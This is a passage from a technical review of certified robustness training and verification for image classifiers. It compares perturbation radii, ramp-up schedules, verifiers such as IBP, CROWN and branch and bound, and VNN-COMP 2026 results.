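The two tests would not be equivalent even if the volumes were exactly equal. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that the overlap between an L2 ball and an L-infinity ball of the same volume approaches zero as a share of that volume as d grows. A rough calculation shows why. A random point in the L-infinity ball, a box of half-width ε, has an average squared change of ε²/3 per value, so its L2 length is close to ε√(d/3). For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 this is 64/255, while the L2 ball of equal volume has a radius of only 53.7/255, so nearly all of the box lies outside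 the ball. The paper concludes that complete protection against L-infinity attacks need not give any protection against L2 attacks.

Adversarial examples aren't random points, however, so volume is a poor guide to where they lie. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) reports that on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the adversarial examples for L2 lay inside the L-infinity ball under test, but certifying that ball gave only trivial guarantees for L2. For the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, most of the L1 ball's volume was inside the L-infinity ball, but none of the adversarial examples were.

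### L2 radii at different image sizes

Papers on Lipschitz-constrained networks often report the same L2 radii on datasets with different image sizes. Hu and colleagues, for instance, cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. The same L2 radius guarantees less and less in L-infinity as the images grow:

| Dataset | Input values | L-infinity guarantee from L2 radius 36/255 | L-infinity guarantee from L2 radius 1 | L2 radius needed to cover L-infinity 1/255 |
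|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 1.29/255 | 9.11/255 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 0.65/255 | 4.60/255 | 0.22 |
| TinyImageNet, 64 × 64 colour | 12,288 | 0.32/255 | 2.30/255 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 0.09/255 | 0.66/255 | 1.52 |

Suppose we enlarge a CIFAR-10 image to 224 × 224 by repeating each pixel in a 7 × 7 block. A perturbation enlarged with the image looks the same and keeps its L-infinity norm, but each change now appears 49 times, so its L2 norm grows by a factor of √49 = 7. An L2 norm of 36/255 becomes 252/255, or about 0.99.

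By this measure, an ImageNet result at L2 radius 1 corresponds to a CIFAR-10 result at 36/255. If both datasets used radius 1, the CIFAR-10 images could change seven times as much per value. The benchmarks still aren't equally hard at the matched radii, because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and its larger images allow finer perturbation patterns.

Pixel radii are also used on data without pixels. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas et al., 2025) compares Lipschitz-constrained networks on 121 datasets, mostly tables of measurements, at L2 radii of 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 255/255. Dividing by 255 has no meaning for such data, and the severity of the test depends on how each column is scaled. The number of inputs also ranges from 3 to 262, so the guaranteed change per input differs between datasets by a factor of about nine. The comparison within each dataset is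 still fair because every method is tested in the same way, but the average over all datasets combines tests of very different strength.

### Training radius and test radius

A certificate depends only on the radius at which the verifier runs, so researchers can train at any radius that produces a good network. They often choose one larger than the radius they verify at. Gowal and colleagues found that this helps robustness generalise to new images. They trained MNIST networks at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and tested each at radii from 0 to 0.45. Their main curves show the best of these networks at each test radius, so a single network may not match the whole curve.

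In CTBench, the training radius differs between benchmarks and sometimes between methods:

| Benchmark | Test radius | Training radius |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 for every method |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 for every method |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 3/255 for SABR and STAPS, 2/255 for the others |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8/255 for every method |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 1/255 for every method |

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues tried training radii of 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the test radius. SABR and STAPS both did best with the largest, so an even larger radius might have suited them better. At that setting the training radius is 3/255, and SABR's small box has a tenth of that radius, or 0.3/255. Where the attack pushes a pixel to the edge of the training ball, the box covers changes between 2.4/255 and 3/255, all larger than any change allowed in the test.

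A larger training radius usually lowers natural accuracy. One of Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP networks for MNIST, trained at 0.2, has a natural accuracy of 99.05%, while another, trained at 0.4 with the same loss schedule, has 98.18%. They used the second network for three of their test radii, with certified accuracies of 95.87% at 0.2, 92.98% at 0.3 and 87.41% at 0.4. These three results have the same natural accuracy, so a reader who takes them for separate networks might conclude that natural accuracy doesn't depend on the radius.

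CTBench lists 98.18% natural and 92.98% certified accuracy as the published result for CROWN-IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3. These are the same figures as for Zhang and colleagues' network trained at 0.4. CTBench's own CROWN-IBP network, trained at 0.3, reaches 98.48% and 93.90%, but the architecture and tuning changed along with the training radius, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

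Kaulen and colleagues deal with this by including the training radius in the search. Their optimiser tunes a factor that scales ε during training and, in methods that use an attack, a separate attack radius. This gives every method the same freedom, whereas letting only some methods train at a larger radius would favour them.

### An unstated training radius

Gowal and colleagues write that they trained their CIFAR-10 networks at the same radii they tested at, 2/255 and 8/255. Zhang and colleagues report in a footnote that Gowal's group actually trained at 1.1 times the test radius, which is probably correct, since Gowal co-wrote both papers. Zhang and colleagues also used this factor, training at 2.2/255 and 8.8/255, so the IBP and CROWN-IBP networks they trained themselves can be compared with each other.

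Anyone who relied on the original text would have trained at a radius about 9% smaller than the one used for the published networks, and might have blamed the method or the code for any difference in the results. It's unclear how large that difference would be, and the published result at 8/255 can't be used to measure it because that run also used the unreported PGD loss.

### What a paper needs to state

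To reproduce a radius, a reader needs the following details:

- The norm, and the test radius as an exact number on a stated scale. Rounding 8/255 to 0.03, for example, reduces it to 7.65/255.
- The means and standard deviations used for normalisation, and whether the radius applies before or after it.
- Whether the verifier and the attack clip inputs to valid pixel values.
- The image size and number of channels after any resizing, which matter most for L2 results, and the formula behind any conversion between norms.
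- The training radius of each method, with any separate radius for attacks or small boxes, and the values that the authors tried.

CTBench uses three radii for SABR on CIFAR-10: 2/255 for testing, 3/255 for training and 0.3/255 for the small box.

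## Training length and perturbation schedules

Papers list the training radius reached at the end of ramp-up, which lasts tens or hundreds of epochs. The lengths of ramp-up and the training after it can change certified accuracy more than the choice of method does.

### Why a run can't start at the full radius

Gowal and colleagues tried to train MNIST networks at a radius of 0.4 without raising it gradually, and none exceeded 11.35% accuracy. A network that answers "one" for every image has exactly this accuracy, because 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images show the digit one.

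The trouble starts with the width of the intervals before training. Shi and colleagues calculated how much each layer of an untrained network widens the average interval:

widening factor = (n/2) × average |w|

Here n is the number of inputs to each neuron and w stands for the layer's weights. The one half comes from the ReLU, which removes half the width on average. With Xavier initialisation, a standard way of drawing random starting weights, the factor is √n/4. For CNN7 without BatchNorm on CIFAR-10, this gives:

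| Layer | Inputs per neuron | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1.30 |
| 2 and 3 | 576 | 6.00 |
| 4 and 5 | 1,152 | 8.48 |
| 6 | 32,768 | 45.25 |

Together, these six layers widen the intervals more than 100,000-fold. At a radius of 8/255, an input interval 0.06 wide becomes thousands wide, so the certified loss is high. If the logits for all ten classes were equal, the loss would fall to ln 10, or about 2.3. Training can reach this loss by shrinking weights or switching off neurons until the output hardly depends on the image.

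At a radius of zero, the upper and lower bounds coincide and the certified loss equals the ordinary loss. The network can therefore learn to classify first, then adjust its weights to keep the intervals narrow as the radius grows. If the radius grows faster, more neurons end up permanently off.

A failed run can also have reasonable accuracy on unperturbed images. Zhang and colleagues used IBP to train eight medium-sized networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, keeping half the weight on the ordinary loss. The median certified accuracy was 24.41%, but the worst network had only 2.07%, despite a natural accuracy of 45.88%. Training seems to have reduced that network's ordinary loss but made little progress on its certified loss. With CROWN-IBP, whose bounds are tighter early in training, the worst of the eight networks reached a certified accuracy of 23.34%.

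### The phases of a run

The 160-epoch run that Shi and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows the usual sequence:

1. Warm-up takes one epoch, at a radius of zero.
2. Ramp-up takes the next 80 epochs, during which the radius grows from zero to 8/255.
3. Training at the full radius takes the remaining 79 epochs.
4. Within this last phase, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, falls to a fifth of its value at epoch 120 and again at epoch 140.

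Papers name the phases differently. Shi and colleagues use "warmup" for the first two phases together, while Mao and colleagues use it for ramp-up alone.

The timing of the learning-rate cuts matters too. Gowal and colleagues cut the rate after 60% and 90% of training in their 3,200-epoch CIFAR-10 runs. Zhang and colleagues moved the cuts to 81% and 95% and used smaller batches (fewer images per weight update). With these two changes, IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 26.48% to 27.32%.

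The simplest ramp-up is linear. If s is the completed share of ramp-up, from 0 to 1, the radius is

ε(s) = s × ε_train

where ε_train is the final training radius. Shi and colleagues use a smoothed schedule instead, with exponential growth for the first quarter of ramp-up and linear growth afterwards. A true exponential curve can't start at zero, but a fourth-power curve has much the same shape. If it joins the straight line without a kink, the schedule is

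ε(s) = (256/13) × s⁴ × ε_train for s up to 1/4

ε(s) = (16s − 3)/13 × ε_train for s from 1/4 to 1

When the target radius is 8/255, the linear schedule reaches 2/255 a quarter of the way through ramp-up, while the smoothed schedule reaches only about 0.6/255. The radius therefore stays small while the network is least adapted to it. Shi and colleagues say they smooth the schedule for stability, but their ablation tests only the other parts of their method and doesn't vary the schedule's shape.

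### Adding the natural loss and tighter bounds

Two other settings often change during ramp-up. The first is κ, the weight of the natural loss, which leaves 1 − κ for the certified loss. Gowal and colleagues lowered κ from 1 to either 0 or 0.5 and reported whichever result was better. Zhang and colleagues tested three schedules for κ with both IBP and CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, single networks gave these results:

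| κ during ramp-up | IBP: natural / certified | CROWN-IBP: natural / certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 40.59% / 28.78% | 45.98% / 33.06% |
| From 1 to 0 | 41.57% / 29.19% | 44.73% / 32.24% |
| From 1 to 0.5 | 50.99% / 27.32% | 54.53% / 30.45% |

Ending κ at 0.5 shifts both IBP and CROWN-IBP towards natural accuracy. Lowering κ from 1 to 0 can improve both natural and certified accuracy, because the natural loss stabilises early training, when IBP's bounds are loosest. It improved both for IBP on CIFAR-10, and more clearly on MNIST at ε = 0.4, where natural accuracy rose from 96.55% to 97.26% and certified accuracy from 83.81% to 85.20%. CROWN-IBP, which already has tighter bounds early in training, did slightly worse on both measures on CIFAR-10 with this schedule.

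The second setting is β, the weight on the tighter of CROWN-IBP's two bounds. Usually β falls from 1 to 0 during ramp-up, which leaves only the IBP bound. Zhang and colleagues measured both bounds during training and found the CROWN-IBP bound far tighter at the start of ramp-up. By the end, the network had adapted to IBP and the two bounds were almost equal.

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 they kept β at 1 throughout, and later results support this choice. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, CROWN-IBP reached 51.72% certified accuracy at this radius when β fell to 0 and 56.39% when it stayed at 1. Part of this gap may arise because the second run didn't use loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the loss directly instead of the margin for each class. With β at 1 and loss fusion, certified accuracy was only 39.56%.

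### From 3,200 epochs to 160

Early IBP-based methods needed very long runs. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), who introduced loss fusion in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, still trained for 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. The following results are for a radius of 8/255, with IBP as the verifier:

| Method | Total epochs | Warm-up and ramp-up | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
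|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP with an added PGD loss, 2018 | 3,200 | 160 + 1,600 | 49.49% | 31.56% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2019 | 3,200 | 320 + 1,600 | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, 2020 | 2,000 | 900 together | 46.29% | 33.38% |
| Improved IBP, 2021 | 160 | 1 + 80 | 48.28% | 34.42% |

The last row gives results for Shi and colleagues' method, averaged over five runs. On TinyImageNet, they reached 17.64% certified accuracy in 80 epochs, compared with 15.86% for Xu and colleagues in 800. The networks also changed, most importantly through BatchNorm in every layer, so these comparisons don't show that shorter training is better.

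The improved method also changes the starting weights. It draws them from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

σ = √(2π)/n

The average absolute weight is then √(2/π) × σ = 2/n, so the widening factor (n/2) × (2/n) is 1 in every layer. This calculation leaves out BatchNorm, which rescales the intervals again.

Two regularisers, extra penalties in the loss, work against loose bounds and dead neurons during ramp-up. For each layer i, the tightness penalty is proportional to

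max(0, 0.5 − Δ₀/Δᵢ)

where Δ₀ is the average interval width at the input and Δᵢ the average at that layer. The penalty is zero until the layer's intervals are more than twice as wide as the input's. The other regulariser compares neurons that are on for every allowed input with neurons that are always off. It penalises a layer if either group contributes more than twice as much as the other to the mean or variance of the layer's values. The weight of both penalties shrinks as the radius grows and reaches zero at the end of ramp-up.

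### Comparisons at equal epochs

Shi and colleagues also trained IBP and CROWN-IBP on the same CNN7, with BatchNorm in every layer and the same schedules. The table gives natural and certified accuracy, averaged over five runs. The three numbers in brackets are the epochs of warm-up, ramp-up and training at full radius.

| Benchmark and schedule | IBP | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | Improved IBP |
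|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4: 70 epochs (0 + 20 + 50) | 97.41% / 87.97% | 97.25% / 87.96% | 97.67% / 88.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: 70 epochs (1 + 20 + 49) | 41.28% / 30.12% | 36.81% / 28.71% | 43.36% / 31.19% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: 160 epochs (1 + 80 + 79) | 46.20% / 32.99% | 41.24% / 30.33% | 48.28% / 34.42% |

Improved IBP has the highest certified accuracy in every row, by 1.0 to 1.4 points. But on CIFAR-10, training plain IBP for 160 epochs instead of 70 adds 2.87 points, about twice the gain from improved IBP at 160 epochs. Plain IBP after 160 epochs is also 1.80 points ahead of improved IBP after 70. Training a paper's own method on the longer schedule and its baseline on the shorter one could therefore reverse this ranking.

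The experiment lengthened both ramp-up and the time spent at full radius, so it doesn't separate their effects. In a smaller experiment on TinyImageNet that does, Shi and colleagues increased ramp-up from 10 to 20 epochs while keeping the total at 80. Certified accuracy on CNN7 went from 17.08% to 17.16% for IBP, from 17.55% to 17.64% for the improved method, and from 17.19% to 16.65% for CROWN-IBP. These are single runs, so the differences may be due to chance.

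In the ablation on CIFAR-10 with 160 epochs, the new starting weights alone gave 32.37% certified accuracy, slightly less than plain IBP. The regularisers alone gave 33.66%, and the two together gave 34.42%. CROWN-IBP gained from BatchNorm, but neither the new weights nor the regularisers made a significant difference to it. Mao and colleagues use the new starting weights for every certified method in CTBench, but the methods probably don't all benefit equally.

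CROWN-IBP's best certified accuracy was 3.87 points higher than IBP's in the 3,200-epoch runs of Zhang and colleagues, but 2.66 points lower in the 160-epoch runs of Shi and colleagues. Loss fusion explains much of the reversal, since CROWN-IBP without it reached 33.07% in 160 epochs, about the same as IBP. The shorter schedule may explain some of the rest, but the networks also differed.

### Current schedules and the 2026 search

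Recent papers commonly train for 70 epochs on MNIST, 160 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 240 or 260 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The 8/255 schedules are at least 50% longer than the 160-epoch run from 2021 that produced five improved IBP networks. The best of these networks reached 34.97% certified accuracy, which CTBench lists as the published IBP result at 8/255. If a newer method beats that result after 240 epochs, some of its lead may come from the extra training.

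The automatic search by Kaulen and colleagues included β, the warm-up and ramp-up lengths, and the κ schedule, which recent work had mostly dropped. They then estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each setting accounted for.

For IBP, the starting and final values of κ were among the most important settings on every benchmark. The best networks were often trained with larger values and longer warm-up and ramp-up than in earlier work. CROWN-IBP also depended strongly on κ, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that researchers should not have abandoned the κ transition. Zhang and colleagues had found that the final value mattered much more than the starting one, but their experiment kept the ramp-up length fixed, and a longer ramp-up gives the starting value more time to take effect.

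The search also supports the older choice of β. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP did best with a high final β at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and a final β near zero at 8/255.

Schedules also mattered for the newer methods. Earlier work had used at most one epoch of warm-up, but the search allowed up to five, and MTL-IBP reached better combinations of natural and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with more warm-up epochs. SABR did better with a longer ramp-up on CIFAR-10 and a shorter one on TinyImageNet, so using the same ramp-up length for every dataset would worsen its results on at least one of them. Since the optimiser changed many settings at once, these findings don't show how many points a longer warm-up or ramp-up adds by itself.

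### What counts as equal training

Giving every method the same number of epochs is the easiest rule to state and check, but it favours methods that learn quickly. In 2021, Bohang Zhang and colleagues designed a network whose neurons compute L-infinity distances. It reached 35.10% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 800 epochs. When Shi and colleagues scaled its schedule down to 160 epochs, it reached 31.56%, almost three points below the average for improved IBP. The shorter comparison is useful to someone who has the compute for only 160 epochs, but it understates what the network can achieve.

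Even two methods as similar as IBP and CROWN-IBP can need different schedules. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.4, Zhang and colleagues trained IBP for 100 epochs and CROWN-IBP for 200, with different batch sizes and learning rates. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy was 2.74 points higher. With the 100-epoch schedule for both, the lead would have been about 2 points. They report that the 200-epoch schedule made IBP worse by one to two points, so using it for both would have widened the lead to roughly 4 points. An identical schedule can therefore exaggerate a method's advantage more than separate schedules do.

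Equal compute is a fairer basis for comparison than equal epochs, because the amount of work in an epoch varies. Shi and colleagues found that an epoch of CROWN-IBP took 43% longer than an epoch of IBP during ramp-up. Batch size also changes the number of weight updates per epoch. Gowal and colleagues' 3,200-epoch CIFAR-10 run used batches of 1,600 images and made 100,000 updates. Another of their runs lasted only 350 epochs but used batches of 50, which works out at 350,000 updates, and it reached 28.30% certified accuracy.

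There is less reason to limit training compute tightly if the aim is to find the most accurate certified network. For the MTL-IBP network from CTBench described earlier, certification took more than seven times as long as training. Each method should have its best schedule, but with the same search budget and maximum length, so that extra tuning doesn't give one method an advantage. Claims about fast training still need results at equal compute, preferably at more than one length. Improved IBP passes a simple version of this test. It beat plain IBP on CIFAR-10 after both 70 and 160 epochs, and took only about 9% longer to train than plain IBP in the 160-epoch run.

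## How the verifier changes the reported number

The certified accuracy of a trained network depends on the verifier, the program that searches for the proofs. Papers have used verifiers ranging from IBP to searches that can run for up to half an hour per image. On one set of CIFAR-10 networks, replacing IBP with such a search reverses the ranking of all six training methods.

### Intervals, lines and splits on one example

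Suppose a network has a single input x between −1 and 1 and the logit margin

margin = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The two ReLU terms come from separate neurons that compute the same value. They cancel, so the margin is 0.5 for every input and the network is robust.

IBP bounds each neuron separately, between 0 and 1. Its lower bound therefore combines a first term of 0 with a second term of 1, which gives 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, the proof fails.

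CROWN, which passes linear bounds through the network, preserves some of the dependence on x. It needs a line below the first ReLU and a line above the second, because a larger second term lowers the margin. The tightest line above is (x + 1)/2. Below, any line ax with a slope a between 0 and 1 is valid. Together they give

margin ≥ 0.5 + ax − (x + 1)/2 = (a − 1/2)x

The right-hand side can fall to −|a − 1/2|. Plain CROWN uses a slope of 0 or 1, which gives −0.5, no better than IBP. α-CROWN, a refinement, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent and reaches a = 1/2, where the bound is 0. No other pair of lines gives a better bound, but a bound of 0 still doesn't prove robustness because it allows a tie between two classes.

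Branch and bound splits the problem at x = 0. Both ReLUs return 0 on the left half and x on the right. They are linear on each half, so the linear bounds are exact, the two terms cancel, and the margin is 0.5 on both halves. The halves cover every allowed input, so this proves that the true minimum margin is 0.5.

Splitting helps IBP much less. On the right half, IBP still bounds each ReLU between 0 and 1, so its lower bound on the margin is again −0.5. The verifier would have to cut that half into at least three pieces, each narrower than 0.5, to prove with IBP that the margin is positive.

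### Branch and bound on an image classifier

Splitting the input range is practical for one input but not for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Halving the range of each value just once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers for image classifiers split on neurons instead. A neuron is unstable if its ReLU is on for some allowed inputs and off for others. Fixing it to one state makes it linear and adds a constraint on the inputs. A typical search runs as follows:

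1. Attack the image. If the attack finds a misclassified input in the ball, the case is settled.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the image is certified.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
4. Bound the margin in each subproblem and discard those with a positive bound.
5. Keep splitting the remaining subproblems until none is left, an attack succeeds or the time runs out.

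With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ subproblems. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that IBP bounds leave 1.26% of neurons possibly unstable in the IBP-trained CTBench network and 3.42% in the MTL-IBP network. CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10, so these are roughly 2,900 and 7,900 neurons per image. Sampling inputs from the ball showed that at least 0.97% and 1.53% of neurons do switch between active and inactive. Checking every combination is infeasible, so the method depends on tight bounds that discard most branches early.

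The rule for choosing the next neuron also matters. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) lists 1,699 branches for one CIFAR-10 network under the BaBSR rule and 6 under the FSB rule. But both took about ten seconds, because FSB computes bounds for several candidate neurons before it picks one. On two other networks, BaBSR needed more than 33,000 and 63,000 branches and ran out of time on 3% and 5% of the problems.

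OVAL, the branch-and-bound program that De Palma used for CC-Dist, saves time in other ways. As *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes, it can process up to 2,000 subproblems in parallel on a GPU, and it bounds the intermediate neurons only once, before the first split. It also handles all rival classes in one search, because De Palma appends a small ReLU network that computes the smallest margin, using min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). With 200 or 1,000 classes, De Palma first drops every margin that IBP or CROWN has proved positive.

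### The same networks under three verifiers

Mao and colleagues verified their six CTBench networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with IBP, with CROWN-IBP and with the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB:

| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Adversarial accuracy | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 67.49% |
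| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% | 67.60% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% | 74.44% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 77.86% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% | 77.05% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 78.82% |

Certified accuracy falls from top to bottom in the IBP column and rises in the MN-BaB column. When IBP is the verifier, IBP training is the best method and MTL-IBP the worst. The ranking reverses with MN-BaB, which uses branch and bound.

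Training with IBP fits the network to that verifier, so a stronger one can certify few additional images. MN-BaB certifies 177 more images than IBP, and the adversarial accuracy shows that at most another 11 can be robust. For the MTL-IBP network, IBP certifies 62 of the 10,000 test images and MN-BaB certifies 6,441. This network's training loss gave IBP a weight of only 0.01, which let it fit the data more freely but made the interval bounds very loose. The training setting that gives the best result with one verifier can therefore give almost no certified accuracy with another.

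These differences make it unfair to compare an older result verified with IBP to a new one verified with branch and bound. Comparing the CROWN-IBP network's 49.92% under IBP with the MTL-IBP network's 64.41% under MN-BaB gives MTL-IBP a lead of 14.49 points. The lead is only 7.30 points when both networks are verified with MN-BaB, so about half of the apparent gain comes from the change of verifier. Even for the IBP-trained network, where the verifier matters least, changing it shifts the result by 1.77 points, about twice the 0.87 points by which SABR improved on the best earlier result at this radius.

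Some published tables compare results from different verifiers. At 8/255, the figure usually cited for IBP training, 34.97%, comes from an IBP verifier, while MTL-IBP's 35.44% comes from branch and bound. The 0.47-point lead is small enough that the difference in verifiers could account for much of it. CTBench retrained both methods, verified both with MN-BaB, and found a lead of 0.13 points.

The error can also favour old methods. A group without the compute for branch and bound might test MTL-IBP with CROWN-IBP bounds, get 23.31%, and conclude that plain IBP training is more than twice as good.

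### Combining verifiers

A proof from any sound verifier is enough to certify an image, so researchers can run several verifiers and count every image that at least one certifies. CTBench tries IBP and CROWN-IBP before MN-BaB to save time.

Running a faster verifier first can increase the number of inputs certified. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) tested an MNIST network with a verifier based on semidefinite programming, a relaxation that is usually much tighter and slower than linear bounds. Alone, this verifier certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes. When a faster linear-programming verifier ran first, the total rose to 36% and the time fell to 72 minutes. In theory, the semidefinite verifier should also have certified the inputs that the linear-programming one did, but it often failed to converge. Attacks showed that at most 48% of the inputs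 were robust, so the 14-point difference between the two procedures was more than a quarter of the possible range.

Modern complete verifiers agree much more closely. Mao and colleagues ran both MN-BaB and OVAL on CIFAR-10 networks:

| Radius | Both certify | Only one certifies | Neither certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 6,436 | 15 | 3,549 |
| 8/255 | 3,537 | 9 | 6,454 |

If the two verifiers had succeeded on unrelated sets of images, they would have disagreed on more than 4,500 images at either radius. Among the CTBench networks, only those trained with MTL-IBP have certified accuracies that fit these counts. If those networks were the ones tested, OVAL certified 10 images at 2/255 that MN-BaB missed, and MN-BaB certified 5 that OVAL missed. Adding OVAL to MN-BaB would then raise certified accuracy from 64.41% to 64.51%. Mao and colleagues decided that this gain was too small to justify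 the extra time.

MN-BaB and OVAL largely agree when both have enough time, so swapping one for the other hardly biases a comparison. Their agreement is weaker evidence about the images that neither can certify, because both combine linear bounds with splits on ReLUs and so probably struggle with the same images. On the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, there would still be 318 images for which neither verifier has a proof and no attack has succeeded.

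### Time limits

A complete verifier with a time limit is incomplete in practice, and the limits vary between papers. CTBench allows 1,000 seconds per image. The paper that introduced MTL-IBP allowed 1,800, and De Palma reduced this to 600 for CC-Dist. A shorter limit can only lower a given network's certified accuracy, so on equal hardware a new method tested at 600 seconds is at a slight disadvantage against results published at 1,800. Hardware also matters, because a faster GPU solves more subproblems in the same time.

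Kaulen and colleagues measured how much a shorter time limit would change their Pareto fronts, the sets of results in which neither natural nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 100 seconds instead of 1,000 still recovered most of the networks on the fronts. On TinyImageNet, this required a limit of about 250 seconds.

| Benchmark | Method | Total time at 1,000 s | Shorter limit | Total time at shorter limit | Reduction |
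|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 1,311 hours | 100 s | 208 hours | 6.3-fold |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 1,585 hours | 100 s | 227 hours | 7.0-fold |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 208 hours | 250 s | 119 hours | 1.7-fold |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 888 hours | 250 s | 445 hours | 2.0-fold |

Kaulen and colleagues say that cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduces verification time on CIFAR-10 more than tenfold, but their own figures show a six- to sevenfold reduction. The reduction can't exceed tenfold, because an image that uses the full 1,000 seconds takes a tenth of the time under the shorter limit, and every other image saves less.

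The 100-second limit leaves many images undecided. The MTL-IBP figures cover about ten networks, so raising the limit to 1,000 seconds added about 397,000 seconds per network. Each undecided image can use at most 900 of those extra seconds, so at least 440 of the 10,000 images were still running after 100 seconds. The time spent under the 100-second limit implies a maximum of about 750. The verifier certifies some of these images within 1,000 seconds, so certified accuracy rises with the limit even if the same networks stay on the front.

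Short time limits are enough to find the best configurations, but results from different limits shouldn't be ranked together. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend long limits for the final numbers in a paper.

The verifier's settings can also favour one training method. For adversarially trained networks on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, De Palma found that looser initial bounds from CROWN worked better than tighter ones from α-CROWN. Looser bounds take less time to compute, which leaves more time for splitting. Kaulen and colleagues used αβ-CROWN's standard settings for every network so that tuning wouldn't benefit one training method more than another.

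### Hard images at VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which teams run their verifiers on common problems and machines of equal cost. Its 2026 edition included a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, which Kaulen proposed. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the six MTL-IBP networks behind it. Kaulen had first run αβ-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds:

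| Benchmark | Network | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

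The standard CNN7 at 2/255 is better on both measures than De Palma's best CC-Dist network, which has 81.55% natural and 64.60% certified accuracy. The verifier does not affect the two-point gain in natural accuracy, but it might explain some of the 1.44-point gain in certified accuracy, because De Palma used OVAL with a limit of 600 seconds.

At 2/255, a better verifier could reverse the ranking of the two networks. The wide network's certified accuracy is 5.76 points lower, but the verifier timed out on more than twice as many of its images, leaving them undecided. If every undecided image turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%.

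For the competition, Kaulen sorted the images by how long αβ-CROWN had spent on them. For each network, the benchmark included two images that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. The 60 problems shared a total time limit of six hours, an average of six minutes each.

| Tool | Proved robust | Found a counterexample | Solved, out of 60 |
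|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 3 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It found as many counterexamples as the best tools but proved no properties. It ran on a machine without a GPU, which probably contributed to the lack of proofs, but the result is consistent with the three-verifier test, in which most of an MTL-IBP network's certificates came from branch and bound.

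The tools that do split also differ widely. αβ-CROWN proved more than four times as many images robust as PyRAT did, and Vibecheck came second. These gaps are much larger than the one between MN-BaB and OVAL, mainly because the benchmark leaves out most of the easy images. The differences in certified accuracy would be far smaller on a full test set. Kaulen also chose the problems by αβ-CROWN's running times, so a selection based on another tool might have produced different gaps.

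The competition penalises wrong answers heavily, and none of the tools in the table received a penalty on this benchmark. Rounding errors can still lead a verifier to certify an image that isn't robust.

### Cheaper verification or stronger verifiers

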